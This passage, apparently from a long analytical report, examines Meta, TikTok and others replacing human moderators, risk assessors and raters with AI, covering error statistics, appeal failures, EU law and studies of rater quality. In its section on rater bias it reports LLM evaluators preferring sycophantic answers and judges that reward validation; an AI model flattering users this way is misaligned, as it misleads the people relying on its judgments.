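But Meta hasn't published these averages separately by language, country or how common a type of post is. Like an overall agreement rate, they could hide many failures on unusual posts. Suppose people and a model each judge 1,000 posts, 50 of them in a language that few of Meta's users speak.

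| | Mistakes on 950 posts in major languages | Mistakes on 50 posts in a minor language | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 (10%) | 5 (10%) | 100 |
| Model | 67 (7%) | 20 (40%) | 87 |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but four times as many in the minor language. Nothing suggests that Meta's results follow this pattern, but the published figures don't rule it out.

The total number of mistakes also depends on how many decisions the system makes:

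mistakes = decisions × mistakes per decision

If the 13% is a reduction in mistakes per decision, and the model makes 50% more decisions than people did, total mistakes rise by about 30% (1.5 × 0.87 = 1.305). Users and staff could then be right that they see more wrongful removals, even if Meta's figure is correct.

It's also unclear which model the tests used. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and, according to The Decoder, recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A figure for Gemini would be weak evidence about Muse Spark until someone tested both on the same posts.

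Four co-chairs of the Oversight Board (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, they welcome possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little training data. They also warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that safeguards have to keep up with fast-breaking crises.

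### What Meta's staff describe

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that broke no rules. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes one employee who called human reviewers "kind of essential" for nuanced decisions. Another had repeatedly tried to contact teams about an issue and found that those teams no longer existed. Meta rejected the criticism, cited its two averages and said that people could appeal.

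The staff called what was left "skeleton teams". Harrison Dupré reports that some had two-thirds or even half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says layoffs had cut some groups by half or two-thirds. Both accounts agree that some teams had lost half their people.

These accounts don't include the total number of decisions the model made, so they can't show how often it was wrong. An employee who deals with difficult cases all day will see many of the model's mistakes and few of the posts it handled correctly, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs may be inclined to blame the replacement. Still, these employees know things that an average can't convey. Meta's tests count wrong removals but don't measure whether anyone remains who can explain them, which is the help the employee looking for a vanished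 team needed.

Meta made other changes around the same time. In May, it cut 8,000 jobs, including some on its safety and integrity teams, according to *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society groups. A little over a year before its March announcement, Meta had ended its third-party fact-checking programme and scaled back much of its proactive moderation. A harmless post might stay down because the model misread it, because the person who would have corrected the mistake had left, or because a rule had changed. The staff accounts don't separate these causes, and Meta's averages address only the first.

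One outside count seems to support the staff. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the monthly rate. But the numbers are tiny for a company of Meta's size, and more people may have reported takedowns to the group as it became better known. The counts also don't show whether a language model made the decisions or how many of the takedowns were wrong.

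The evidence so far fits a system that does better on typical posts and worse on some unusual ones, with fewer people available to correct those mistakes. It also fits a system that does better on nearly every kind of post, but whose remaining mistakes have become harder to correct. Meta could help settle which is right by publishing error rates for each language alongside the number of decisions.

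### TikTok's 97%

TikTok also announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. The company emphasises how much moderation software already does. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection.

Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, describes what the software misses as the part that matters. She told Elton that moderators protect the public from this material, which includes terrorism, child sexual exploitation and self-harm. The article presents the fired workers' side of a dispute, and Ouazar gives no figures.

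TikTok's own figure is compatible with her view. Three per cent of 188 million is about 5.6 million videos in three months. If those were just the next ones in the queue, better software could probably handle them. If the software had missed them, they are the hardest 3%, and a success rate measured on the other 97% doesn't apply to them. The figure also counts only removals, so it leaves out harmful videos that both the software and the moderators missed, and harmless ones that a moderator decided to leave up.

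Shares like this depend heavily on what a platform counts. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of a tool that softens hate speech for moderators, cites the 2024 transparency report of X, formerly Twitter. X removed over two million hate speech posts, and 99.75% of them required human moderators. This percentage isn't directly comparable to TikTok's, which covers every kind of video, including spam and nudity, and measures how TikTok detected them. X's figure covers only hate speech, where context matters a great deal, and measures how often human moderators were needed.

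### Slang, small languages and local news

Moderators are often valuable because of where they come from. Someone who grew up with a language can tell a friendly insult from a threat, and may know that a politician's nickname became a slur last month. Guidelines don't list all of this, and what they do list is soon out of date.

But platforms didn't always have such people. In 2018, anti-Muslim propaganda spread on Facebook in Sri Lanka before and during riots that reportedly killed three people. A consultancy hired by Meta later found that the company had only two reviewers for Sinhala, the language of much of the propaganda. APC describes similar neglect in Myanmar, where the company invested too little in people who knew the language while hatred of the Rohingya minority spread on the platform. When a language has only two reviewers, a language model that reads it passably would be a big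 improvement.

Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. It also says they can adapt to niche subcultures and to changing code words, emoji and slang. A system can process a language without moderating it well, and Meta hasn't published accuracy figures that would show how well its systems moderate each language.

Independent tests help only a little. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested four language models on 4,500 hand-labelled comments from YouTube and TikTok, 1,500 each in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. The models judged the comments with and without a short description of the video. Common failures included misreading slang, sarcasm and comments that mixed scripts. The best of the models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Opus, are now well behind the leading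 ones, so these failures are more useful as things to test for than as a description of current systems.

Local data can make a large difference. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier built for Singapore, where people mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The classifier uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, from an existing OpenAI model. It outperformed several commercial and open-source systems on a set of 17 benchmarks, and the Singapore government uses it. The researchers credit high-quality local data and good multilingual embeddings. This is encouraging for automation because no large model needed retraining, but someone who knew Singapore had to supply the examples.

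In *Mod-Guide* (2026), members of ethnic and religious minority communities contribute texts about what they find insensitive, and software retrieves relevant passages for a language model to use when it gives feedback on a post. Communities can add texts without anyone having to retrain the model. *Mod-Guide* also notes that little research has tested this kind of retrieval for minorities in languages other than English and in poorer countries, the settings where platforms had the fewest moderators to begin with.

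Reclaimed slurs are a good test of whether a model takes into account who is speaking. A slur may express affection or pride when members of a group use it among themselves, but be an attack when an outsider uses it. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how language models handle such posts. Its starting hypothesis is that general-purpose models will do better than models trained specifically for moderation, which overfitting may have made less sensitive to context. If that is right, a platform could make its model worse at judging these posts by training it on more and more of the platform's own past decisions.

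Tests of this kind are also limited to posts that are at least a few months old, because researchers have to collect and label them before running the models. The tests can show whether a model knows last year's slang, but not how quickly it would catch a new rumour during a riot. To measure that, a platform would have to go back after a crisis and check what its system did hour by hour.

Human moderators don't necessarily know what is happening during a crisis either. Rosen wrote in November 2020 that some policies, such as the rule against unverifiable rumours that could lead to imminent violence, required information beyond the post itself. That information sometimes came from news reports or from trusted partners with local expertise. A language model with access to the news could use some of it, but local partners still need someone at the company who will respond when they make contact.

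### Where will the next human decisions come from?

Meta trained its moderation models partly on decisions that people made when users appealed, according to heise online. These decisions were a sensible choice of training data because appealed cases tend to be contested and a second person has looked at them. But getting more of them depends on people continuing to review posts, and Meta is cutting that work by more than 90% for some types of content.

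Suppose moderators review a million posts of one type each month, and a new code word for a drug appears in one post in 10,000. They will see it about 100 times a month, and some of them will probably work out what it means within a few weeks. If the company has them review only 10% of those posts, chosen at random, they will see it about ten times a month, which may still be enough for them to work it out.

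The remaining posts won't be a random sample, though, because a platform mostly sends people the posts that the model is unsure about or that a user disputes. If the model confidently classifies posts with the code word as harmless, the platform has no reason to send them to a person. The dealers who wrote them won't appeal, because their posts stayed up. Unless another user reports one, moderators may never see the word.

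Training on appeals has the same problem. Users appeal when a platform removes something they posted, so appeals produce many examples of wrongful removals and few of violations that the model missed. Over several rounds of training, a model could increasingly leave up content that it should remove. There would then be fewer successful appeals, which would look like progress. Reports from other users would partly counteract this.

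A platform might also fill the gap with the model's own decisions. If the model had misread a phrase in 10,000 posts, a new model trained on those decisions would learn to repeat the mistake. Meta could train Muse Spark this way when it moves from Gemini, but neither heise online nor The Decoder reports that it does. Both describe training on decisions that people made.

Language models need fewer labels than the classifiers of 2020, and a policy team can explain a new code word to them in a sentence. The people who remain may also be better at the job. Meta says it will strengthen an internal team of specialists in its rules, and a few thousand careful decisions by such a team could be more useful than a million hurried ones. Aswad and colleagues want real decisions audited regularly and people involved in retraining the models.

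How the platform chooses posts for such audits matters more than how many it checks. A random sample that includes posts the model left up would let the platform estimate what the model misses, which appeals can't do. But 10,000 random posts a month would contain the code word only about once, and would include about ten posts in a language that makes up 0.1% of the total. So the platform would have to sample small languages more heavily and give reviewers some time to look into posts that merely seem odd.

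It also has to keep people who can recognise the oddity. Moderators' decisions from 2024 record what a phrase meant then, so a new reviewer can't use them to work out what it means now. In 2020 Facebook reversed much of the damage within one quarter because many of its reviewers were at home, waiting to start work again. In 2026 Meta is letting contracts with outside firms expire, and it has already disbanded some of its own teams. If it finds next year that its models no longer classify posts in a language correctly, it may have to find and train people who speak that language before it can fix the problem.

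## Who hears an appeal, and who can raise an alarm?

Meta can test whether a language model removes the right posts, but some of what its reviewers did is harder to test because it depended more on their position in the company than on their accuracy. Someone who hears complaints may be able to get a bad rule changed. A reviewer who must approve a product can refuse, and an employee who sees something dangerous can tell a manager or, if that fails, a newspaper. A more accurate model does none of this unless the company gives it the same powers and someone acts on its reports.

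### A cartoon with 215 appeals

In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user replied to a post with a cartoon. It imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Facebook removed it sixteen months later, when it had three views and nobody had reported it.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the cartoon's removal to a Media Matching Service bank, a store of images that Meta has already judged. Software converts each stored image into a string of data called a hash, looks for posts that match it, and takes the action set for that bank. A human reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank, so either a second person made the same mistake or the safeguard didn't work.

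The software then removed copies of the cartoon across Facebook. Meta wouldn't let the Board publish how many. Users appealed 215 of the removals, and reviewers decided in the user's favour 210 times, or 98%. Each of those decisions restored one post, but the cartoon stayed in the bank and could trigger more removals. An automatic alert about the successful appeals reached Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed the Colombian user's comment. The cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then admitted the mistake and reversed the remaining removals. The Board couldn't tell whether the engineers had passed the alert to the people who were supposed to review it.

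A person made the original error, and software repeated it. The reviewers who heard the appeals did their stated job very well. A language model with the same 98% rate would have restored as many posts and left the bank unchanged.

If Meta had divided the 215 appeals at random among 1,000 reviewers, only about 20 reviewers would have seen the cartoon more than once, so few could have noticed that it kept coming back. Software that counts the appeals for each image can find the pattern much more easily, and here it did. But Meta had nobody who had to act on the alert by a certain date and was allowed to take the image out.

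The correction also depended on luck. The user who went to the Board seems to have been one of the five whose appeals failed, because Meta decided that the cartoon broke a separate rule against inciting violence. The 210 users who got their posts back had no reason to complain further. If reviewers had decided all 215 appeals correctly, the case might never have reached the Board.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes a partial remedy called an "appeals circuit breaker". Once an image has a small number of successful appeals, and a reasonable ratio of successful to unsuccessful ones, the software stops acting on it until someone reviews it again. Meta didn't give the thresholds, but if they were, for example, five successful appeals and a success rate of at least half, the breaker would have paused the cartoon by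 its tenth appeal at the latest.

This automates much of the path from an appeal back to the rule, without relying on anyone's memory. But no single team runs all the banks, and Meta said only that it expected more teams to adopt the feature. It also refused to publish each bank's error rate, arguing that the figures would mislead because a later step may correct an early error. In the cartoon's case, the later step corrected 210 posts but not the bank.

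### When the same system decides the appeal

A circuit breaker works only if some appeals succeed. Appeals over the cartoon succeeded because reviewers looked at the picture again. If software had checked each appeal against the same bank, it would have found a match every time and rejected all 215. No alert about successful appeals would have gone off, and the bank would have appeared to make no mistakes.

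The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes how Meta's system removed a video about a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, then rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score. No person reviewed either decision. Meta had temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove posts from Israel and Gaza.

People who want a post taken down can have the same experience. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a user who reported an AI-generated image of an Indian public figure as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without review, and later closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the Board selected the case.

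An appeal is more useful when the user can add something that the first decision didn't take into account. On the Board's recommendation, Meta let people who appealed hate speech removals indicate what they had meant. In February 2024 it received more than seven million such appeals, and eight in ten users chose to add this context. A third of those said the post was a joke, and a fifth said they were raising awareness. Some were no doubt lying, but without this option Meta couldn't have considered their explanations.

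The Board's 2024 paper also describes a complaint that did change the software. A classifier had removed a Brazilian Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, although the words "Breast Cancer" were at the top in Portuguese. The Board advised Meta to get better at recognising text in images, and Meta did. Over 30 days in early 2023, the improvement helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

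In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026), the Oversight Board set out the principle that when people lose a whole account, an appeal isn't effective if it puts the same decision through the same automated process. The Board had received more than 750 usable public comments. Many came from users who didn't understand why they had lost their accounts, and some said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal. It doesn't object to AI in appeals, but it wants the process to consider what users write and to prioritise human review in edge cases. Edge cases are still difficult to recognise, since a model can be confident about a post that a person would find doubtful. The decision was a pilot and contains no formal recommendations.

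Meta said in March 2026 that people would still make the final decision on these appeals. InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026), relaying reporting by The New York Times, describes an English-teaching page with almost a million followers that Meta disabled for alleged fraud. Meta didn't identify the offending post, and it rejected the appeal without further review. A person may have made that decision, so the case doesn't prove that Meta broke its promise, but the page's owner would have had no way to tell.

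A correct decision can also come too late. In October 2026, Instagram disabled the account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, on the day of its nationwide demonstrations. *Unrühmliche Unternehmensgeschichte* (Ballweber, 2026) reports that Meta apologised and said its AI had mistaken the account's unusual activity for a bot's. Users couldn't reach the account for hours, and its administrators waited even longer for access. The organisers reject the explanation and accuse Meta of censorship. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that other critics make the same accusation because the bans often hit queer and progressive accounts and come without clear reasons.

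### Getting a warning through

In the account-ban case, Meta nearly missed the complaint that led to the ban. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, and a third post with a sexual insult. Meta didn't review the threats promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, and they passed her complaint to internal teams. After the first review, Meta removed only the insult. After a second escalation, it found the threats and permanently disabled the account.

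The Board agreed with the ban but objected that anyone without such contacts would have had no recourse. The case supports keeping people who can escalate, since Meta's ordinary systems had missed two death threats. But escalation can also be unreliable. The first one led to a review that overlooked the threats, and most people don't know anyone at the company. A model that read all of the account's posts about the journalist together might have found the bullseyes sooner.

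The Board wants companies to set up dedicated channels for journalists and others at high risk. A model could sort the messages, but someone with the authority to act would have to receive them. In 2026, the Meta employee who kept trying to contact teams that no longer existed had no success, even from inside the company.

### Who can refuse to approve a launch?

Some of Meta's reviewers judged planned products instead of posts. Before a new feature or algorithm change reached users, risk assessors considered whether it might violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content, and the product team couldn't launch it without their approval. In 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported, citing internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments.

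Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then verifies for itself that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default, and the product team decides whether to involve them.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated decisions. The documents show that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Those areas presumably include many routine changes, so the two accounts don't directly contradict each other. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automation could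 cut duplicated work but that people need to check the automated system.

The AI system may well be better than an assessor at remembering every requirement, but the bigger change is in who can stop a launch. An assessor used to be able to hold one up by refusing to approve it. Now the team that wants to launch describes the project, decides whether it is unusual enough to need a human reviewer, and confirms its own fixes. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, points out that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly evaluate them on privacy. Meta does evaluate product teams on how quickly they launch. Krieger says some earlier self-assessments turned into box-checking that missed significant risks.

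A questionnaire is also least likely to cover new risks. Suppose a new feature lets strangers find teenagers through shared playlists. The team might answer every question honestly and get instant approval, because whoever wrote the questions never thought of playlists. Meta's auditors could catch this afterwards if they look beyond the answers on the form.

An assessor who can only advise can't stop a launch. Some OpenAI testers felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update, but the company launched it anyway. A company can also have software block any launch that fails a check. Then it matters who can override the block and whether anyone outside the product team hears about it.

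### Raters as witnesses

NPR relied on documents and on current and former employees. One of them, who was close to the risk reviews, called the change "fairly irresponsible" and said, "We provide the human perspective of how things can go wrong." Two former employees asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

Moderators have spoken out too. Lynda Ouazar publicly described what TikTok's software misses, and in November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian about wrongful removals. *Meta-Beschäftigte werfen der KI-Moderation falsche Löschungen vor* (Dobler, 2026) covers these accusations for German businesses, along with Meta's response and companies' rights in the EU.

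Testimony like this is selective, so it is most useful as a reason to investigate. A regulator who hears that a team no longer exists can ask the company to explain who does that team's work now.

Automated systems' records are better than people's memories, and in principle an investigator could read all the records. But the company holds them, and an outsider has to know what to ask for. A rater can leave the company and describe what happened there without being asked, though a confidentiality agreement or fear of retaliation may prevent it. If AI replaces the raters, engineers and policy staff can still speak out, as Meta's risk assessors did, but they see far fewer individual cases.

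### What European law preserves

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022), which is in force, requires some human involvement in appeals. Article 20 lets users of online platforms contest moderation decisions, including a refusal to remove something they reported. Platforms may not decide these complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and suitably qualified people must supervise the decisions (quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). Article 12 also requires that users be able to contact the company by a means that doesn't rely solely on automated tools (in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*).

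The law is less clear on whether a person has to look at every complaint. Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), by Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, argues that this isn't required. The word "supervision" leaves room for people to oversee the process as a whole. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, also says that complaint-handling systems must be subject to human review, but doesn't say this of each complaint. Article 20 gives some support to the stricter reading too, because it refers to "decisions", and a decision on a complaint that no person has looked at seems to rest solely on automated means.

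The DSA, as adopted by the European Parliament (2022), also requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. That is more than the two averages Meta has volunteered about its language models. But the EU's 24 official languages don't include Sinhala, or Arabic and Turkish, which many people in the EU speak. Even an accurate error rate wouldn't show whether anyone had removed a wrongly banked cartoon from its bank.

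Regulators have begun to enforce the rules on appeals. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram weren't letting users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations*). Users couldn't explain why they were appealing or supply evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Any reviewer, human or not, therefore had little information beyond what the first decision had used.

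Meta has promised a text box and room for up to three files. These promises are now legally binding, and Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA* (30 November 2026). In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026), Ströbele Romero reports that Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored wants Meta to explain who will check the evidence and what part automation will play. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of its investigation doesn't mean it has found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content. The Commission has no other open case about Meta's content moderation or complaint routes.

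Three days later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) addressed scam advertisements. Its possible remedies include giving human reviewers adequate training and resources to recognise them. The findings are preliminary, and Meta can still respond.

Users in the EU who lose an appeal can also turn to an independent dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, had found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases by May 2026, according to *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026). People bring only disputes to the Centre, so that count isn't an error rate, and InternetUA notes that platforms don't have to follow such bodies' decisions. But the Centre also reported striking, recurring problems. At Meta, 210 separate successful appeals had failed to get that kind of pattern corrected.

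### Is a nominal reviewer enough?

A company could try to satisfy a human-review rule by having someone click to confirm whatever the software decided. Griffin and Stallman expect more of this if the law requires a person to review every complaint. They cite research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to software, and note that moderators already work under demanding quotas. Other scholars give six reasons for keeping people involved, and Griffin and Stallman think three matter most for appeals. People can correct the system's errors, justify its decisions, and help users understand them, but someone who only clicks to confirm does none of this.

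Reviewing the seven million hate speech appeals of February 2024 at one minute each would take roughly 117,000 hours, or a month's work for some 780 people at 150 hours each. At five minutes each, it would take about 3,900 people. Griffin and Stallman put Facebook's moderators at 15,000 worldwide. Reviewing every appeal is therefore more feasible than it sounds, at least for this one policy, but a minute is barely enough to read a post and the user's explanation.

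They would prefer a smaller, better-trained and better-paid staff to study representative samples of decisions, work out what triggered the errors, and correct the system. In general, anyone about to lose an account should be able to reach a person. This would put people between the appeals and the bank, where the cartoon case had none. But a representative sample of all removals might not have included the cartoon. It stood out because 215 people objected and reviewers looked at the picture again, so the staff would still have needed those individual reviews as evidence.

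If only 2% of appeals succeed, the software may be excellent, or the reviewers may be confirming almost every removal. A platform could find out which by mixing in some removals it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reverse. To test whether successful appeals also lead to a correction of the rule, it could add a harmless image to its bank of banned images, have staff post the image from test accounts and appeal the removals, and time how long the image stays in the bank.

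## How well did human raters do these jobs?

A company that replaces its raters loses their unstated jobs only if the raters were doing them. The fair comparison is with raters as they actually work, often in a hurry and far from the people who write the guidelines. How well they rate is a useful place to start, because a rater who picks the wrong answer through haste probably won't notice that the question was odd.

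### Accuracy and consistency

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people chose between two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

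An LLM judge was still a poor substitute for the users. Even with their stored memories in its prompt, it predicted their clear preferences only 60% of the time, and it chose the personalised answer much more often than they did. Averaging over many labels may cancel out the users' inconsistency, but it won't remove the judge's bias towards personalised answers.

Raters are more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two answers were and gave exactly the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, depending on the kind of similarity. Among nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the average correlation between any two people's scores was 0.97.

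Low agreement can also overstate how much raters disagree. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compares people and two LLM judges on pairs of research ideas. Two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time, while the two LLM judges did so 82% of the time. But people directly contradicted each other on only 10% of pairs, and the LLM judges did on 7%. Most of the gap in agreement arose because people differed more often on when to call a tie.

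Raters' accuracy is easier to assess when researchers know the right answer. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) took pairs of long factual answers and planted errors in one of each pair. Non-expert raters picked the answer without planted errors 77% of the time, excluding the 18% of judgments in which they declared a tie. GPT-4o picked it 63% of the time with a short prompt and 78% with a detailed one. With a tool that checked claims on the web, it reached about 80% with either prompt, slightly better than the human raters.

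Crowdworkers, the cheapest raters for companies to hire, performed worst. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave 165 of them the coding instructions from published studies. Language models agreed with the studies' human coders about as often as those coders agreed with one another, but crowdworkers agreed with the coders less often. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers, mostly because of inattention and poor quality. They still had to pay all 41, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $41 to $93, compared with $69 for local students.

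### Fatigue

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which the researchers interpret as working on autopilot. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, "excellent" on the usual scale, so that number alone would not have revealed the decline.

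The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but their agreement held steady during the biggest increase in speed. Agreement depended more on how close together in time they labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of one another and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The researchers point to university deadlines, which spread the later work over more days. But students who labelled the same tweet in the same minute may have been sitting together, and if they compared notes, the early agreement was inflated.

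The labelling tool also had a field for comments, which the project didn't use. We don't know whether the students had anything to report, but people whose standards shift over a few weeks would have trouble noticing a gradual change in a model.

### Do raters reward length and flattery?

Human feedback is often criticized for teaching models to ramble and flatter. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews several studies in which annotators tended to choose longer and more agreeable answers. The average effect can be small, as in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), where the chosen answers were only about three words longer than the rejected ones. But individual choices can still be bad. Among the labels in Anthropic's data that looked most biased towards length, *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) found that the preferred answers often contained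 factual errors while the rejected ones were more accurate.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes flattery from agreeing with a user who is right, which much earlier work did not do. The Meta researchers had a language model grade how much each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more validating one in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a five-country dataset designed to capture differing values.

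The datasets differed most on users' moral claims that the grader considered invalid, where the gap was 23.4 points in favour of validation in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. A company can therefore reduce flattery by changing which raters it asks and how it asks them.

Replacing human raters with a model might make sycophancy worse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that LLM evaluators preferred sycophantic answers about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that de-emphasised them. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect, and values picked at random increased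 inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some human labels may already come from a model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen signs of LLM use. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site, admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions. Nine researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the 2026 survey itself.

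Nobody can reliably detect whether someone used a chatbot. The researchers who suspected it mostly relied on an AI-like writing style or an unusually fast finish. A preference label has no writing style, so a rater who pastes two answers into a chatbot and copies its choice leaves even less evidence. The survey covers written answers, so it can't show how common this is among people who choose between answers. When it happens, the company pays for a person's judgment but gets a model's mistakes, and it lacks the independent check it thinks it has.

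### What happens when a person checks the model's answer?

Many organisations keep human raters but show them the model's answer first. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 crowdworkers, who checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggestion such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked it correct or incorrect. (Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from its purchased electricity, and Scope 3 those from the rest of its supply chain.) The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

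They varied three things at random:

- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and the others didn't.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of those suggestions were wrong and three were right. The main measure for this report is what the researchers call undercorrection:

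undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ wrong suggestions shown

Someone who accepted two of the four wrong suggestions would score 50%.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI in a seemingly unrelated survey. People who viewed AI more favourably let more errors stand and were less accurate overall, although sceptics rejected more correct suggestions. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. It is still a correlation, because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random.

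Having to supply the correct figure made people reject fewer suggestions, right or wrong. This group was slightly more accurate, at 68% compared with 66%, because it left more correct suggestions alone. This difference in accuracy disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference.

The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that violated a definition in the instructions.

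This helps explain why a person who checks a model's answers may stop doing the unstated jobs. To find the emissions figure unaided, a rater must read the table, and may discover that the company reports two figures for the same scope or that the rules don't cover its case. A rater who only has to decide whether the model's answer of 533 is right can find that number in a plausible cell and move on. The experiment also suggests that people object less when objecting takes more work. If having to type one number discourages them, having to write to the author of the guidelines probably discourages them more.

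The reviewer's mistakes may also come to resemble the model's. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who corrected machine labels made more systematic errors, and fewer random ones, than people who labelled from scratch. A company that later tests its judge against corrected labels will overestimate how good the judge is.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show that the suggestions caused the missed errors. The rules about emissions may have been too hard for crowdworkers. Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones, and some wrote to the researchers to say they enjoyed the task, so laziness isn't an obvious explanation.

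### Time, penalties and secrecy

Whether raters do any unstated work depends heavily on their employer. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) describes Kenyan court records about Sama, a contractor that moderated Facebook posts for Meta. Moderators had 70 seconds to read a post, find any violation, decide and apply a label, and the company later cut this to 50 seconds. At that pace, a moderator who spends five minutes working out a strange phrase falls six posts behind.

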